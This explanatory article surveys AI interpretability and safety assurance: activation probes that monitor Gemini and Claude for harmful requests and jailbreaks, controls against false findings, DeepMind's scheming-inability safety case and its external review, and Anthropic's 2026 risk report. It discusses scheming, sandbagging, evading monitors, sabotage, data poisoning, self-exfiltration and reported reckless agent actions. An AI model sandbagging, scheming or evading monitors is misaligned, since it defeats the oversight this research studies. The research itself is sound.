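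Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's risk assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", because the company collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgement. Without a rule set in advance for which internal findings would stop a release, outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight such findings carry.

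### Amodei's aim for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, train it further to correct any they found, then scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how companies test and release their most capable models.

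Amodei also made a less ambitious prediction, betting strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He worried that AI might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

By December 2026, Anthropic had made internal checks a regular part of its audits but had not shown that they reliably find most problems. Internal tools made little difference on average in AuditBench, and they did not help Karvonen and colleagues predict the effects of editing prompts. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the internal tools revealed more about a problem that the model was already mentioning in its answers.

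It is also hard to test whether the tools detect "most" problems, since nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems to compare with what they find. Anthropic has until the end of 2027 at the latest to meet its goal, while Amodei's longer-term bet ends sometime between 2030 and 2035.

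## Activation probes that monitor deployed models

Auditors examine a model before its release, but users later send it requests that no auditor tried, so developers also monitor models in use. Activation probes need so little computation that they can check every request, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe only does a little extra arithmetic on them. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes "really simple, really boring" and said he had become a convert.

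### How a linear probe works

To build a probe that recognises harmful requests, researchers collect examples and label each one harmful or harmless. They run the model on every example and record its activations, often at one layer near the middle. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into an estimated probability that the request is harmful. An algorithm adjusts the w's and b until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay the same.

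Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the trained probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −2. A request that produces the activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. One that produces (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, a probability of about 12%. Real layers have thousands of activations for every word fragment, and the simplest probe averages the scores of all the fragments in a request.

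Developers then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

A probe that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones can still raise mostly false alarms. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The probe catches 99 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are real.

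Drug trials have the same problem when few of the drugs tested work. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a tenth of its value in the example.

A developer that refused every flagged request would refuse ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. It can instead send the 1,099 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. If that classifier confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 94 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 90% of the remaining alarms are real. The slower classifier processes only about one request in 900.

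### Probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could improve on simple probes. They expected a probe that used only a few of an autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar requests better, because it would rely on essential concepts, such as danger or violence, and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples.

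Researchers trained probes on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other datasets. The test included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature could not properly separate even the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder had also discarded useful information, since linear probes did worse on its reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves.

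Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. The team removed such differences before the comparison, so the linear probes benefited from the autoencoder too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could identify similar flaws, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, objects that such tests mostly use clean, well-labelled data and may underrate autoencoders in messier conditions.

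Marks, whose team at Anthropic had planted the hidden goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, questioned what the comparison showed about autoencoders. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better.

### Why Nanda urged caution

The linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar requests, using a measure called AUROC. The 80,000 Hours interviewer had understood this kind of result to mean that probes detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that people would probably be more impressed than they should be.

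One reason is that the probe detected harmful requests from users, which is different from detecting that the model itself intends harm. Nanda still found the result useful, because the probe could recognise a harmful request from the activations even when some jailbreaks persuaded the model to help. But detecting requests for hate speech is not evidence that a probe could detect a model planning sabotage.

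Nanda also said that good figures for real-world use were hard to get because people had not yet had much chance to try to defeat such monitors.

An AUROC of 0.999 is also easy to misread. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. At 0.999, a harmful request scores below about 0.1% of harmless ones on average. Among a million requests, that could mean 1,000 harmless requests score higher than the harmful one, although ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than this deliberately difficult test.

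### Probes in Gemini

By January 2026, Google had deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary programming and defensive security work.

The researchers tested the probes on kinds of input that differed from the training examples. The most revealing test used inputs averaging more than 900,000 word fragments, in which a harmful request was surrounded by ordinary computer code. All three methods in this table read the same requests:

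| Result | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long inputs wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long harmful inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
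| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe failed on long inputs because it averages the scores of all fragments. Suppose 100 harmful fragments score 5 each and the other 899,900 fragments score −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as a harmless input's. The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then takes a weighted average over every run of ten fragments and keeps the highest result, which in this example would be 5.

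Keeping the highest score can produce false positives on long inputs, because they contain many harmless passages that might score highly. One of the probes that relied on the highest individual scores caught all of the long harmful inputs but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short inputs and conversations. Training on long ones gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much. When setting the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Another developer could reasonably choose a different weighting, because the choice depends on how they judge users' convenience against the harm an attack might do.

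Even with this weighting, the selected probe was not accurate enough to be used alone to refuse requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the rest resembled the ordinary short requests in the test, only about 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be harmful. Passing the doubtful cases, 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

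How well such monitors would hold up against determined adversaries is less certain than these figures may suggest.

### Probes in Claude

Anthropic screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its constitutional classifiers are separate language models trained on artificial examples, which Anthropic generates from written rules about what Claude may discuss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a linear probe that reads activations from Claude as it writes. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

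final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the Haiku classifier work well together because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the proportions using the test data itself, which tends to overstate performance, but equal proportions did nearly as well.

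Anthropic tested the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier two-stage version without a probe refused slightly fewer, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing. In use, the probe therefore mainly reduced the computing needed for monitoring. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing for the system, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

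Anthropic also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The false-alarm rate therefore can't be higher than about 0.05%, but nobody can tell from this figure how many refusals were justified. For example, if 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in five would be justified.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get past the system, and found one serious weakness. That rate, 0.005 per thousand attempts, is the lowest of the four systems compared. But with only one failure, the upper confidence bound is about 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. The count alone does not establish that the new system is harder to defeat. The attempts were also not independent, since testers learn from their failures.

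### Accepted on results

Google and Anthropic adopted these probes because they performed well in tests, and nobody had to explain how Gemini or Claude represents a harmful request. This is close to the pharmacological standard. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their successful probe had found a single concept of harmful intent or a mixture of many other concepts. Marks argues that a probe used only to classify inputs should not count as interpretability, because nobody uses the meaning of its direction.

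Like a drug's approval, the evidence for a probe applies only to the conditions tested. A developer that had tested the simple probe only on short requests would not have known that it missed 99% of harmful long inputs. Each new model also needs its own probe and new tests, because its activations differ. Goodhart's law would apply if a model were trained to avoid a probe's alarms, because the model could learn to evade the probe while still behaving harmfully.

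Knowing a mechanism still helped with the long inputs. The researchers understood the probe's arithmetic, though not the model's, so they could see why averaging would hide a short harmful passage and design a probe that avoided this.

The tests also measure how many harmful requests a monitor flags, which is only a proxy for what the public cares about, how many attacks it prevents. Someone whose request Claude refuses may find the same information elsewhere, and a flagged request may have come from someone who could never have carried out an attack.

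### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for results that arise by chance. If researchers test 10,000 places and accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false result at each, they should expect about ten false results.

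*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, maps of influential inputs and searches for circuits have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

One experiment used BERT, an older language model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, a probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed signs of improvement.

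A probe can succeed on a network with random weights because the network's activations still depend on the input words. "Wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations, and the probe can learn which patterns go with which label. Its success then shows that the information was in the text, but doesn't show that the model computed anything useful from it.

### A proper comparison group

A probe's equivalent of a placebo group is a set of networks with the same design that lack the learning in question. If B random networks are tested and k of them do at least as well as the real one, the result has a p-value (the chance of so good a result if the real network were no different from the random ones) of at most

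(k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, the p-value is about 1%. Twenty networks are enough to bring it just below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Different comparison groups answer different questions:

- Randomising all the weights shows what a method finds in a network that has learned nothing.
- Randomising the layers but keeping the trained numbers that first represent each word shows what the layers add.
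- Shuffling the labels shows how well the probe can appear to do when there is no real pattern to learn.

The second kind of comparison can reveal real but modest learning. In Pythia, a small language model, a probe on the initial representations of place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. The model had learned some geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

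A company that only wants to block harmful requests does not need to compare its probe with one trained on a random network's activations, because a random-network probe that caught these requests reliably would also be a good filter. The company should compare its probe with other filters, as Kramár and colleagues did. It needs the random-network control if it also claims that the probe reveals what the model has recognised. Anthropic makes a claim of this kind when it likens the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions". The distinction would matter more for a probe meant to detect deception by the model, because a probe that only recognised stories about deception could miss a lie in an ordinary conversation.

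Even an explanation that passes this test may be incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two parts each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only one part, whichever it is, predicts every output correctly. Researchers can discover that both matter by setting each part to 1 in turn when the input is 0 and seeing the output change. If two such parts produced a dangerous behaviour, a developer who found and removed only one would leave the behaviour intact.

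### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? They know the probe's arithmetic exactly and have measured its errors on several kinds of labelled input.
2. What remains unknown? They do not know which concepts in the model the probe relies on, or how many harmful requests pass unnoticed in real use.
3. What evidence fills the gap? Developers use test sets that differ from the training data, trials on real traffic and people who try to defeat the monitor.
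4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? The simple probe's failure on long inputs shows that it may not reach far. A probe for cyberattacks also provides no evidence about a model's own intentions.
5. How do people find errors and correct them? Users may complain about wrongful refusals, but someone who gets past the monitor has no reason to report it. Developers can retrain a probe cheaply once they find a failure, though they cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

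## Proposals for writing understanding into AI safety cases

Developers can use a probe without understanding the model it monitors, but some researchers think developers should have to show that they understand a model before releasing it. Early proposals called for understanding the network itself, while recent ones focus more on the argument for using it.

### Early proposals

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan hoped that developers could use mechanistic understanding to decide whether to release a trained system. They would work out whether the system could cause human extinction and might try to, and refuse to release it if so. They would have to judge this from the system's structure, because a dangerous system might do its damage the first time anyone used it. That would require a reliable way to read the system's mechanism and a theory of which structures are dangerous.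 Researchers had neither, and Filan noted that they could not satisfactorily define "belief" in computational terms.

Another researcher objected that few people understand even a laptop mechanistically, although engineers design laptops to be understood. Filan replied that only a system's developers would need to understand it. The critic doubted that anyone could trace how a laptop loads a website down to individual logic gates, and guessed that an AI system understood this way might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. People can rely on laptops because different specialists understand different layers, and engineers specify how the layers should fit together. Nobody has written such specifications for the parts of a neural network.

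In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed evaluating developers' understanding of their model in addition to the model's behaviour. A deceptive model might pass every behavioural test of its goals, but people who could explain what it was doing would be harder to fool. Nobody had a way to measure understanding, which the proposal required.

In 2024, Anthropic sketched a hypothetical safety case based on interpretability. Broadly, researchers would learn to recognise deceptive planning in a model's activations, check their methods on deliberately misaligned models, and then look for such planning in samples of the real model's work. This would require tools that rarely miss deceptive planning, which the AuditBench results suggest developers still lack.

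### A case built on missing abilities

Google DeepMind tried to avoid the problem of understanding a model's goals by arguing that the model could not do severe harm whatever its goals were. Mary Phuong and colleagues made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which means knowing its circumstances, such as how people monitor it, and using that knowledge.
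2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Phuong and colleagues tested stealth with five tasks and situational awareness with eleven. One stealth task required the model to do something forbidden and then remove the traces, and another required it to write prohibited content that a monitor would not notice. A safety argument based on a model failing such stealth tasks needs almost no mechanistic understanding, because a model that cannot cover its tracks is easier to catch, whatever the reason it fails.

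### What outside reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised the case as unusually explicit but found serious gaps. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the case. They followed the method of *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which people support a safety claim with an explanation and then search systematically for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail.

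The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither company's normal controls stopped the mistake. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents. But a saboteur who can make one damaging change look like an accident may not need much stealth.

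A model may also need less situational awareness of its own than Phuong and colleagues assumed in their tests, because its instructions, memory and software tools can give it a great deal of information about where it is working. The researchers mostly tested the model without these, but employees would use it with them.

The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. On two of the five stealth tasks, the comparison with people did not favour DeepMind's conclusion. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file before it could finish its work, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

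DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either ability, but a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could make both results wrong at once. If the stealth and awareness results each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be only 0.25%. If there is a 3% chance that sandbagging makes both wrong, that chance is at least 3%.

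The reviewers also compared the case with safety engineering in other industries, where engineers may have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion independent, representative tests without a failure. Even then, a behavioural test could not distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. Evidence from inside the model might help distinguish them, but DeepMind's case included none.

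The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding for an exploratory paper. Their questions about its scope would matter either way. DeepMind had not defined severe harm precisely, and "internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

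### When the argument expires

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. That period ended in September 2025, counting from the paper's publication in May. The reviewers called this limit informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a validity period as an explicit length of time during which people treat an audit's conclusion as valid, and says they should revisit the conclusion if the system changes enough to undermine the audit's assumptions. If a company gives a model permanent memory or access to more tools a week after the tests, it should therefore reassess the safety case even if the validity period has not ended.

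An argument from missing abilities also expires because developers are trying to add those abilities. A model that plans well and understands its situation is more useful, but it would also be better at scheming. If it became stealthy enough to hide its abilities, it might get the same low scores as before, and developers could wrongly conclude that the safety case still held.

By August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield thought such arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They cited the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents had shown in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limited ability was still the main reason METR, an independent evaluator, tentatively agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

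### What a decision-maker has to understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system. Companies are under pressure to release products quickly, and AI can produce a coherent-looking safety case that nobody has properly thought through. The paper proposes a way for outsiders to check the writers' understanding directly.

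Barrett and colleagues take their idea of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For her, it is roughly a commitment to a connected body of information that is based on fact, responds to evidence and lets people draw conclusions that are not obvious. They want the person responsible for a deployment to understand four things:

1. The safety justification, which consists of the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe.
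2. The system in its context, including the model's tools and permissions and the people who oversee it.
3. The decision, including its purpose and what would happen if it were wrong.
4. The choice of that decision over alternatives, such as a smaller trial.

Someone who mastered the rest of this list but neglected the alternatives could give an excellent answer to the wrong question. The list has no separate item for the model's inner workings because they matter only if the safety justification depends on them or if people cannot understand the system well enough without them.

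The company must then show that the available understanding is sufficient, using four tests. The invented coding assistant from earlier shows how each might expose a problem:

| Test | What people check | A possible problem with the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | The argument is logical and survives attempts to refute it | The case relies on engineers reading every change, but the assistant writes code faster than they can read it |
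| Tethering | The evidence supports the claims | The 20,000 test tasks all give the same year |
| Simplifications that are true enough | Known inaccuracies do not undermine the decision | The developer treats the model as if it behaved identically in tests and in use |
| External coherence | The case agrees with outside knowledge, or explains why it differs | The developer ignores what security experts know about disloyal employees |

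A safety case can also be too coherent, because an organisation can remove contradictions by omitting awkward facts or experts who disagree. Barrett and colleagues therefore want people to look for what a neat argument leaves out.

The decision-maker also writes a statement about their own understanding. They should be able to reason through the case, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if some evidence were weaker, challenge it, and say how to revise it. They can rely on specialists for some parts, but they must say which ones and why that trust is reasonable. One proposed exercise is to defend the case without help from AI.

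The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on each gap. A developer may not know how a model stores the capitals of countries, but this hardly matters for a coding assistant. Not knowing whether a particular date can trigger sabotage could change the decision.

### The trial at RobotCorp

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share workplaces with people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Four people spent 12 weeks playing the experts writing the case and the person making the decision, with support from a team leader and the method's developer.

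The team first considered using DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made part of RobotCorp's own. This did not work, partly because DeepMind had assumed oversight inside Google, and a customer gets the model without Google's staff and controls. DeepMind's case also concerned severe harm, which the earlier reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, but RobotCorp wanted to prevent any death and any loss above $10 million.

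The team narrowed the proposal from general use to writing product code. They then changed the decision again, so that RobotCorp would decide only whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, not whether to deploy the agent. Barrett and colleagues consider this their main success because trying to demonstrate understanding changed both the system and the decision.

The planned safety case would claim that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divided this allowance among three sources of harm:

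1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

Such a calculation can reveal a gap. The draft allowed up to 1 in 40,000 for scheming through product code, which was the whole allowance for scheming and left nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's computers. The team said it had not yet settled this division, and it had not derived the overall target of 1 in 10,000 either.

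Most of the case relied on controls outside the model. Physical limits on the robots would restrict the damage from bad code. Several tools would check the agent's changes, and two engineers would review the important changes without first seeing the agent's explanation. Another tool would look for harmful code that the agent had split across several harmless-looking changes. The team did not need to know the agent's goals, because it assumed that the agent might be misaligned and could write code at least as well as the company's best reviewer.

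According to British government guidance on disloyal employees, people need capability, opportunity and motivation to do harm. A comparison with this guidance showed that the draft RobotCorp case barely covered motivation and did not consider that the agent might manipulate employees. Better knowledge of a model's internals could someday help assess its motivation, but a company can design controls without that knowledge if it assumes the model is motivated to do harm.

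### What the trial did not test

The team devised exercises to check a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody did them. The team also had no evidence that the proposed controls worked, so it could not test whether evidence supported the claims about them or calculate the remaining risk. It produced a plan for a safety case, which a real company would still have to complete.

The trial also did not compare the method with ordinary safety-case practice. The participants could draw on the earlier review of DeepMind's case, which had already found many of the flaws that made them change course. A fairer test would give similar cases, some with hidden flaws, to teams with and without the method, then compare how many flaws each team found and how often it rejected a sound case.

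Barrett and colleagues also sketched how the method might apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Since no such AI exists, the evidence would have to support a theory about a whole class of systems. They suggested that learning that people cannot understand a very advanced AI might be useful, because it could give a decision-maker a reason not to build or release one.

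### When a partial account is true enough

Elgin's approach suits partial interpretability because an account can be useful without being literally true. For example, physicists can treat gas molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false but helps explain why heating a sealed container of gas raises its pressure. Barrett and colleagues call such a deliberate inaccuracy a felicitous falsehood if it makes the important structure easier to see.

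Whether an inaccurate account is good enough depends on its use. Suppose a researcher uses the Clock formula to describe a small addition network that actually follows the Pizza method. The formula is accurate enough to show that the network represents numbers as positions on circles, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the network's mistakes, which only the Pizza method explains.

The same reasoning applies to the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A direction labelled "being in a test" may also represent other things, but the label can still be accurate enough to support the conclusion that recognising tests improved the model's score. It is not accurate enough for estimating the misbehaviour rate in real use from the rate under steering.

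People need some idea of how a simplification is wrong before they can call it true enough. Physicists, for example, know that the ideal gas model is inaccurate at high pressure. Researchers with a partial account of a language model often cannot say what the unexplained part does, so they cannot show that ignoring it is safe. They are assuming that it is, and an assumption that may be false is weaker than a simplification with known limits.

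Barrett and colleagues found the same weakness in DeepMind's case when they examined four of its simplifications, such as treating an AI's stealth as equivalent to a human's. None qualified as true enough, because three had too little evidence behind them and DeepMind's team had replaced the fourth.

### What an audit of mechanisms would require

Existing rules do not settle how much explanation is enough. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly, but that the accompanying guidance does not make clear how much transparency this requires. US consumer regulators are more specific about loans, requiring a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending to identify the behaviour that led to the refusal. Neither rule specifies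 how to examine a model's mechanism.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes eight requirements that together cover an audit from beginning to end:

- Experts in the field where people will use the model define what it must do to be safe.
- Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate their account of them.
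- Auditors translate the explanation into terms the experts understand and estimate how much it covers.
- After a correction, auditors check that it lasts and look for side effects.

The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot automatically locate the relevant circuits at scale, and they cannot faithfully translate what they find into the experts' concepts while measuring how much the explanation covers. Without a measure of coverage, auditors might be able to show that one circuit causes a fault without being able to rule out others.

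An example from medical diagnosis shows why translation is difficult. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, imagines a neuron that activates when a patient is 72. It might respond to age, medical risk or any number above 50. Auditors could test it with a young patient who has many risk factors and an old patient who has few. If they mistook a risk neuron for an age neuron and removed it to prevent age bias, the model might stop detecting real dangers.

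Barez's planned system would let a doctor ask what influenced an AI model's diagnosis and request a permanent correction. A second model would read the first model's activations and answer questions about them. If it reported that a patient's hair colour had influenced advice about surgery, the system could adjust the first model's weights until the second model answered "no" when asked about hair colour. The system could then repeat the question on new cases to verify the correction.

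Asking the model the same question again would give weak evidence on its own, because the system had just trained the model to give that answer. The auditors could run a better check by changing only the hair colour in a patient's record and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Evidence that people will act on

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that even a correct internal finding may not persuade anyone to stop using a model. Suppose a tool reports that an AI's proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people cannot see why, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that a company would make an expensive decision, such as withdrawing the model, based on the tool's report alone. It expects convincing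 evidence to include some behaviour that many people can recognise as bad.

Internal evidence could help investigators find that behaviour, perhaps by leading them to a request that makes the model do something plainly harmful. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard, because enough effort might make any model look misaligned. Steering raises the same doubt, because a developer could blame the intervention if a steered model deleted files. The developer would find it harder to excuse an unaltered model that deleted files in response to an ordinary request.

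Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people interpret behaviour they have already seen. If a model sabotages research, its activations might help show whether it did so deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals when it concluded that Claude Fable 5 knew some of its reckless actions were wrong. Redwood expects such evidence to support a conclusion about the behaviour but not to be the main basis for it.

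Developers could also use detectors to compare ways of preventing misalignment. One reader objected that repeatedly improving a model against a detector might teach the model to evade detection. Training against any measure carries this risk, and Redwood accepts that the method would be more useful with a more robust detector. Staff who trust the evidence could restrict what the model does even if they could not persuade the company to withdraw it.

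Redwood Research's argument is about how people respond to evidence, and that response could change. If a tool repeatedly predicted misbehaviour that people later observed, they would have good reason to take its next warning seriously. Redwood allows for this when it says that internal evidence could be enough if behaviour supports it fairly directly.

The argument is also about proving that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case has to justify the claim that it is safe. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls for auditors to add mechanistic evidence to behavioural tests. This is compatible with Redwood's view, because it is much easier to prove from behaviour that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

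A developer could reduce the problem of persuasion by deciding in advance which internal findings would delay a release. Redwood Research suggests that such findings could trigger existing commitments, or even a legally binding contract. The developer would first need to test the detector on both harmless and deliberately misaligned models. Otherwise, it might have to delay safe models and still release dangerous ones that the detector misses.

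## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. In February it had called the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The misalignment part of the report mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks its own use of the models is more likely to lead to catastrophe than customers' use. A misaligned model inside the company could sabotage safety research, poison the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers. A developer therefore needs a reason to trust a model before its staff start using it, even if it never releases the model.

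### How the argument works

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as saying that such understanding might take "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Although the definition concerns what happens inside the model, Anthropic has to estimate the danger mostly from other evidence.

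The company divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour in many situations, so tests should have a good chance of revealing it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = P × H × U

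where P is the probability that it exists, H is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum for all three kinds. As Mowshowitz points out, this is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on the estimates. Anthropic supports them with a series of claims:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The models probably lack strong covert abilities | They do badly on tests of reasoning without writing it down and of disguising their actions |
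| Known misalignment will do little catastrophic harm | The bad actions seen so far served a task or were not systematic |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the real training, and alignment tests |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment will do little harm | Mostly experience with earlier models |
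| Safeguards will probably stop most harm | Monitoring, restricted computing environments and code reviews |
| The list of dangers is good enough | An analysis of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic thought these claims implied a very low risk, but settled on "low" because it had become less certain.

### How much the internal evidence counted

Evidence from inside the models backed up the behavioural evidence. It comes up once in Mowshowitz's account of the main argument, where findings from natural language autoencoders offer some reassurance that the models were not hiding abilities during tests. It also contributed to the alignment tests. Anthropic could have made much the same argument without this internal evidence.

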